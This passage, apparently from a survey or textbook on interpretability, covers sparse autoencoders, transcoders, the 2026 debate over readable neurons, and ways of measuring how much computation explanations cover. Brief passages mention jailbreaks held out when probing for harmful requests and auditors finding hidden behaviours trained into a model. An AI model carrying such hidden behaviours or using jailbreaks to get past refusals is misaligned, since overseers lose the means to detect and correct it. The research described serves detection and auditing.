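loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total activation of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

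The penalty favours explanations with few features. Suppose x is (3, 4). The SAE could use two features, one along each axis, with activations of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. Or it could use a single feature, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If the model often produces activations in that direction, the SAE will tend to learn it as one feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) will recover the features the model uses if the model represents them as directions and only a few are present at a time. If either assumption is wrong, the SAE will still produce a list of features, because training will reduce the loss anyway.

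### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first applied the method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of neuron activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

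Many features were specific in a way the neurons were not. One responded to DNA sequences and raised the probability of further letters such as "AGT". No neuron did this, and DNA made up only a tiny share of the text that activated the most similar neuron. One of the researchers also rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which, using passages from across the whole range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

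Some of the features surprised the researchers. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The larger SAE had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers eventually found that the third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a feature they would have been unlikely to look for.

An obvious worry was that the method might work only on tiny models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs of increasing size, all of which explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations with fewer than 300 active features per token on average. The larger SAEs contained many features that never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens:

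| Features in the SAE | Share never active | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero and the misspelling "rihgt" in three programming languages. It did not activate on the same misspelling in English prose.

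The researchers then set features to values far outside their normal range. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, it gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. These effects matched what the features had seemed to represent, which is good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about their ordinary role, because they don't normally take such extreme values.

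The researchers picked these examples because they were striking or easy to interpret. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write and test explanations. The features were much easier to explain on average. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so the SAE was not simply rediscovering neurons.

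However, the researchers had changed the part of the model they studied as well as its size. The one-layer SAEs described the activations of MLP neurons, whereas the Sonnet SAEs described the residual stream at the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. They showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in a large model, but they did not explain how the MLP layers compute those features, which the team at Google DeepMind had been unable to work out.

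### Random networks and different seeds

To check their method, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a network that had learned nothing, which they made by randomly shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE found many features that responded to a single token, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, and used it to judge whether tokens in other passages were correctly marked as activating the feature.

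In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The test could still give low scores, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between random and trained networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. A check that had worked in a one-layer model was therefore less informative in larger models, where researchers needed it most.

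This is probably because text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network still produces a consistent pattern of activations for the word "nature", so an SAE can find a feature for "nature" and a language model can easily explain it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, regardless of layer. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, a difference the scores did not reflect. This shift is what one would expect if the model were computing more abstract properties.

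SAE features are more reproducible than neurons, but they still vary between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, trained an SAE on each, and matched every feature in one to the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features also depend on the SAE's size, as the splitting of the base64 feature shows. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small SAE gives a coarse summary of a finer set of true features. If so, different SAEs can all be useful descriptions, but none is a definitive list of the model's features.

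Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers can't check how many an SAE has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, instead tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This is a serious problem for explained variance as the usual measure of quality, because 71% is close to what Templeton and colleagues reported for Sonnet. The 7–9% figure may not apply to language models, since their activations may differ from the artificial data in important ways.

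### Comparisons with simple probes

Researchers also tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. The natural alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. Researchers must choose the concept in advance, but a probe takes little compute to train and uses all the information in the activations.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE features for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They expected SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a classifier that used a few meaningful features should capture the concept itself. To test this, they held back some jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals.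 They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful prompt.

The linear probe scored 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did much worse. Those that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. On the unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

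*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion across a wider range of classification problems, including ones with few examples or many wrong labels. SAEs outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

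Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They thought SAEs were still useful for some purposes but unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

The results from random networks count against automated scores more than against SAEs. As Heap and colleagues point out, an SAE may be correctly describing the simple structure that a random network passes on from its input. Bricken and colleagues had a separate argument that their features reflected what the model had learned. They trained the SAE only to reconstruct activations, with no information about how the rest of the model used them. If the DNA feature still makes DNA more likely in the output, that effect must come from the model. This argument supports only the features whose effects researchers have checked, and millions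 remain unchecked.

The comparison with probes may also have tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. A probe can find only what a researcher already has in mind, while an SAE might reveal something unexpected, as it did with base64. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this fault before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the SAE had prompted. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect similar faults, so even here the SAE's advantage may be convenience.

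It is also unclear whether the failure on harmful requests comes from the method or its current implementation. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Or the model might have such a concept that current SAEs miss. Researchers have continued to improve SAE designs, and Smith and colleagues considered one, the Matryoshka SAE, a promising sign. They also noted that Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting requests related to the misuse of biology.

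These replies make a good case for using SAEs to explore models, but a weaker one for the original hope that SAEs would break a model down into its true parts. Smith and colleagues doubted that a definitive set of such parts exists. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction also reduces the model's performance, so the features do not capture everything the model uses.

### Transcoders and current uses

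A list of features does not show how an MLP layer computes them, so the team that studied athletes expected SAEs to be of limited help. An SAE might find features for "Michael", "Jordan" and "plays basketball", but a researcher would still have to work out how thousands of neurons turn the first two into the third.

Transcoders try to avoid the neurons altogether. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its input, it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

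loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

Here ŷ(x) is the transcoder's prediction, which it builds from a few active features as before. Researchers can then study the transcoder in place of the MLP layer. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and adds to another. Multiplying the direction an earlier feature adds to by the direction a later feature reads from shows how strongly the first affects the second. In the athlete example, one feature might detect the full name and add the direction for basketball. But the transcoder is checked only on its output during training, so it may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP layer.

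Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another as the model processes a particular prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* why each graph covers only one prompt. When features overlap, the weights connect many pairs of unrelated features, just as each feature in the pentagon partly activates its neighbours. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so most of these accidental connections have no effect. Describing how features interact on all prompts requires separating the accidental connections from the real ones, which the researchers consider a central obstacle.

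By 2026, researchers used SAEs and transcoders mainly for exploration. The tools helped them form hypotheses about puzzling behaviour, find faults in datasets, steer models and trace how models reached individual answers. Researchers no longer had to train their own for every model, because some developers published ready-made sets. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, includes transcoder features from Gemma Scope 2, a collection made for Google's Gemma 3 models. A language model writes many of the feature descriptions, and they vary in quality. The description of one feature in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 identifies the word "fact" and common continuations such as "sheets" and "checking", but also includes speculation about whether the feature represents the concept of a fact or something less specific.

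## Are individual neurons readable in later layers and large models?

After 2023, much of the field turned from individual neurons to learned features. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata thinks that most neurons in image and language models do something a person can understand, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to re-express its activations as features. He had hand-labelled the image patches in the curve detector study and later started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, though most of the explanations were poor.

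Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay also withdraws one of Cammarata's own best-known findings.

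The dispute that followed mixes three claims. The first is that researchers can describe a neuron, for example as a detector of references to Colorado. The second is that this description predicts when and how strongly the neuron will fire on new text. The third and most ambitious is that researchers understand the network's computation, which depends on how a very large number of neurons work together. Most of the new evidence concerns the first two claims.

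### The late layers of InceptionV1

The Circuits thread began with the first five layers of InceptionV1 and included only a few examples from later ones. Cammarata recalls that the researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the neurons look even less coherent than they were.

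To show this, he trained a version of the network with the same model size and training data, but with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret, and the rest of the network is broadly readable too. He has put the network online so others can look through its neurons.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read. Instead, the neurons in small networks covered coarser concepts, so a small network might have one neuron for cars in general and a large one many neurons for particular kinds of car. This agrees with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*,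 which had earlier found that size by itself does not make image networks easier to interpret.

These results matter because they cover the late layers, which the early research left out. They suggest that the difficulty there had an ordinary cause and that early success was a better guide to the rest of the network than it seemed in 2020. However, the 99–100% figure comes from a network with a different architecture from the one researchers had failed to read, and someone who has to understand an existing model cannot change its architecture. This is less of a problem if current models already include the same changes, as Cammarata argues they do. The figure also depends on one research group's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

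### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised a report on the essay in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could check this with the methods they used on the curve detectors. If Cammarata is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron strongly, and a cat's face with the V edited out should activate it much less than the unedited face.

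The finding that Cammarata withdrew concerns a circuit he and Chris Olah discovered in 2019, which *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Such storage is useful only if later neurons do recover it, and Cammarata now reports that none do. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

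Many researchers had therefore relied on a single case, and its discoverer no longer believes in it. This removes a piece of evidence for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens. The results from toy models and the argument for expecting superposition in the residual stream of language models remain valid.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things related to those it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated things.

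When a network uses superposition, concepts share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so knowing one thing the neuron responds to reveals almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, however, each thing a neuron responds to should be closely related to at least one of the others.

A determined person can find a link between almost any two concepts. In a famous warning from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to similar failures in AI research, where several popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against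 an explicit alternative.

The alternative to recursive generalization is that neurons combine concepts arbitrarily and researchers invent the connections. One could test this by showing raters sets of things that a real neuron responds to, along with artificial sets drawn at random from the things that several neurons respond to. If raters found connections about as often in the artificial sets, the connections would not be evidence for recursive generalization.

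This objection applies less to observations made during training, because a researcher can see whether the intermediate steps occur and in what order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original, flawed architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too spread into neighbouring concepts.

### How many neurons have one main job?

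To count the jobs of neurons in current language models, researchers have to allow for a change in how the neurons work. A neuron in GPT-2 computes one weighted sum of the residual stream. Most newer models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two sums, the gate and the up value, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The function SiLU works much like the one in GPT-2's neurons, so the neuron is strongly active mainly when the gate is positive. The sign of its activation then depends on the up value. If the gate is 4 and the up value is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If the up value is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise add. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

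In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%. Results were similar in other models, including some with trillions of parameters. By contrast, the 2023 OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most lenient measure.

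Cammarata describes the 90% as a rough guide. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far the researcher looks into weak activations, which also caused problems in the curve detector study. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In smaller samples where the researchers looked only at strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

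Errors in the tools can also make neurons seem to respond to more unrelated things than they do. One tool examined only the preceding text, so it attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Counting poles (the two sides of a neuron) instead of whole neurons makes the result look somewhat better. A neuron whose two sides did unrelated jobs would count as two clean poles, with one job each. If 90% of poles were clean and the two sides of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean on both sides. The difference may be smaller in practice, because some neurons appear to use mainly one side.

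It is also hard to say why the figure is so much higher than in 2023, because the models are newer, the tools are much better, and the criterion is different. The OpenAI project scored how well an explanation predicted activations, whereas the 90% figure is about how many functions a pole has. Applying the new methods to GPT-2 XL would show how much of the increase comes from the models.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

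Most earlier studies described a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it provides some support for Goodfire's position from outside Goodfire.

They give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron helps the model answer "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, since hacking tools and the Bible are unrelated. But it promotes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

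To read a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one stage of a computation changes each number at a later stage. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a single fixed rule for translating a vector in the middle of the model into the words it tends to promote. Averaging can miss effects that depend on context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards those positions.

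Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three common objections to studying neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | They usually are, but the neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact |

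The researchers also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, to see whether the model behaved as the readings implied.

The result for facts is the most surprising, because the Google DeepMind team had tried for months to explain how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, and failed. If the new finding applies there, the neurons that contribute to "basketball" for Michael Jordan might separately represent basketball, Chicago and famous athletes. That would answer part of the team's question. But the team also wanted to understand why those neurons fire on the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" together and not on other combinations, and knowing what each neuron adds does not explain this.

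In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they output, without training anything or collecting labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than trained classifiers. Neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

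### Testing whether descriptions predict firing

Goodfire published its technical results in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Curt Tigges had previously led the study of how circuits vary with training and scale, and Cammarata co-authored the new paper.

The researchers began by tracing which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire in each context and how later neurons used its output, rather than by comparing the texts that activated it. They then grouped contexts in which these connections were similar, and called each group a mode. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and the researchers accept that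 some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Grouping contexts by whether the network processes them in the same way is better than grouping them by resemblance between texts, because it depends less on a rater's imagination. Researchers still have to choose how similar the connections must be, and a looser threshold would give fewer modes.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text.

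Random text makes this test fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can pick out a passage on Denver from passages on cookery and tax law, even if the neuron actually responds only to Colorado's sports teams. Strong activations are also rare in ordinary text, so false alarms can outnumber correct picks even when the judge's error rate is low. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly pick 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its picks would be right. A more demanding test would use passages that are close to the description but do not activate the neuron.

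In the simulation test, the judge used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The researchers removed the neuron's real activity, which made the model's predictions worse, and put the simulated activity in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that the best achievable simulation could undo. For instance, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best achievable simulation would lower it by 0.08, a typical simulation would lower it by about 0.058.

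This is stronger evidence than detection because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires each time, in the ways that affect the rest of the model. But it covers only strong activations and one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how much error would build up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once.

The agents also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The artificial curves in the InceptionV1 study had a similar effect. Writing such text from a description that only sounded plausible would be very hard, so this is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most.

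### Dependence on the text

All these results might depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, praised Goodfire's work but wanted to know what its dataset contained. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that hold on ordinary web pages may fail.

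The commentator suggested several harder kinds of text, including random words, rare tokens known to make models behave oddly, system prompts, and jailbreaks. Another was a made-up sequence whose rule the model has to work out from the prompt, without help from anything it memorised in training. The commentator also proposed that an explanation of the model's internals should count as successful if it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

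In the bracket experiments, simplified attention heads matched the originals on familiar strings but not on new ones, which is some reason to take this objection seriously. Nobody knows whether neuron descriptions fail in the same way. If a neuron has a mode that ordinary text almost never triggers, a description based on ordinary text would leave it out.

### How many neurons a model needs on each token

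Tigges and colleagues also tested how much of the model matters at any one time. On each token, they kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6% less probability than before.

The result means that weak activations, which researchers find hardest to describe, contribute little to most predictions. It does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a different small set matters for each token. The finding supports concentrating on strong activations, but an average over all tokens can hide serious damage to an ability that the model rarely uses.

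A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noticed that these figures came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in the other three families of dense models too (those without separate experts):

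| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, a researcher reading one description per second would take more than three days to read those needed for a single token. The researcher would still have to work out how the neurons affected one another.

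The study's title overstates its results, because the study does not test whether the neurons are readable. A larger model could need more neurons because each one handles a narrower concept, as Cammarata saw in his image networks. Part of the increase may also come from the test itself. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms, and they may have to keep more neurons to stay within that limit. The group plans a separate study to check the 90% claim.

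inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert in each layer, which processes every token regardless of what the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

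Routing may also make neurons look more specific than they are. If a router sent mainly place names to one expert, even an unselective neuron there would seem to specialise in place names. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They concluded that much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. They have not tried this on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Routing also cannot explain the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts.

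### From readable neurons to the whole computation

Researchers can build circuits out of neurons as well as describe them individually. The research lab Transluce showed in November 2025 that such circuits can be both sparse and faithful, as inneratom-ai acknowledges. Neurons are part of the model itself, so researchers who use them instead of transcoder features do not have to worry that a learned replacement computes the answer differently. As with circuits of attention heads, though, a neuron circuit's faithfulness applies only to the behaviour and inputs tested.

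The connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a model working near its full capacity probably stores features in superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition in both would create too much interference, and it is more useful in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Linsefors also notes that a method for breaking up a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but many of the apparent connections between them would still be artifacts of overlapping directions.

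The best-known responses to the essay came before Goodfire published its measurements. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. The November paper answers the charge that it was little more than a hunch reasonably well, at least for one model. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Jacob Hilton, of ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

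Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's workings researchers understand and Cammarata's is about how many poles have one main function. ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter model, at least approximately, but could not work out the model's accuracy from its weights. If understanding a model requires being able to do that, a complete list of neuron descriptions for a language model would be only a starting point.

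Such a list would leave out how the modular addition network works. A researcher could correctly describe most of its neurons as waves of a certain frequency, and predict their activations almost perfectly, without realising that the network adds numbers by combining angles. Cammarata accepts that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter, and he told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far.

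## How much of a whole model's computation do explanations cover?

Even a complete and accurate list of neuron descriptions would not show how much of a model's performance the descriptions account for. To measure this, researchers usually replace part of the model with its explanation and check how much worse the model performs. They score the drop in performance in several ways, and the same explanation can look nearly complete on one score and poor on another.

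### Three measures of coverage

Variance explained compares the activations an explanation produces with the real ones. If x is a list of real activations, x̂ is the explanation's version and x̄ is the average over many inputs, then

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect copy of the activations scores 100% on variance explained, and always predicting their average scores zero. This measure is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the model uses the activations. For example, a layer might output two numbers, the first with a variance of 99 and the second with a variance of 1. If later layers use only the second number, an explanation that reproduces only the first explains 99% of the variance but none of the model's behaviour.

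Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers record the loss of the normal model, the loss with the explanation substituted, and the loss with the layer removed altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with explanation) / (loss with layer removed − normal loss)

If the three losses are 3.0, 3.3 and 10, the score is 6.7/7.0, or about 96%. The score is this high mainly because the baseline is so poor. A loss of 10 is close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. If the researchers had instead replaced the layer with its average output and the loss had risen only to 5, the same explanation would have scored 85%.

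A stricter measure is the amount of training compute that would give an equally good model. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more compute. For this example, assume that it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 and could in principle fall all the way to zero, so it has no irreducible part. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only about 3%. The explanation raised the loss by a factor of 1.1, so

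share of compute = 1.1^(−1/0.05) = 1.1^(−20) ≈ 0.15

The explanation scored 96% on one measure, but when it is substituted into the model, the model performs about as well as one trained on 15% of the compute.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. The table shows the same rise of 0.3 in three models of different quality, with the loss after removal at 10 in each:

| Normal loss | Loss with explanation | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of compute |
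|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.3 | 92.5% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 3.3 | 95.7% | 15% |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 96.3% | 6% |

Better models have a lower normal loss, so a fixed error looks slightly less serious on the first score and much more serious on the second. The compute measure seems more informative for large models, because the last small reductions in loss take the most compute and probably reflect many of the abilities people want to explain.

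However, this measure depends on the assumed relation between loss and compute. If 1.7 of the loss were irreducible and the rest were proportional to compute to the power −0.15, the example would give 25% instead of 15%. The measure also doesn't show what share of a model's mechanisms an explanation captures. Adding a little noise to every layer could raise a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.3, which would give the same 15% even though all the mechanisms were still in place.

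### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

The best-known compute figure for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that replacing the activations of a single layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Under the assumptions of the first example, this corresponds to a rise in loss from 3.0 to about 3.37, which would count as 95% of the loss recovered. Readers could form very different impressions of the same SAE depending on which figure they saw.

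Most studies report only loss recovered or, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet, variance explained. There is not enough data to say what share of training compute a typical sparse autoencoder preserves.

Explaining a whole model means replacing many layers at once, which can raise the loss far more than replacing one. If replacing one layer raised the loss by 1%, the model would still match one trained on 82% of the compute. If replacing each of 18 layers raised the loss by a further 1%, the total rise would be about 20%, and the model would match one trained on 3% of the compute. In practice, errors from different layers might partly cancel or make each other worse, so researchers have to measure the combined effect.

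Researchers call the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations predicts a large fraction of this error, so it is not just random noise. The size of the error on each token is also predictable, and larger SAEs tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

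Errors can be predictable for different reasons. An SAE with no feature for some concept would make a similar error whenever the concept appeared. An SAE with a feature for every concept would also make a perfectly predictable error if it always returned activations 10% too small. The study therefore divides the unexplained variance in Gemma 9B, a Google model, into absent features, other linear error, and nonlinear error, which a linear function can't predict. A larger SAE can add absent features, but it may not remove errors that come from the way SAEs encode their input. The study reduced the nonlinear error, in part by using SAEs trained on earlier components of the model.

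### How an attribution graph is built

An SAE's features describe what a layer contains. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are meant to show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the Google DeepMind team had used in its long attempt to explain neurons.

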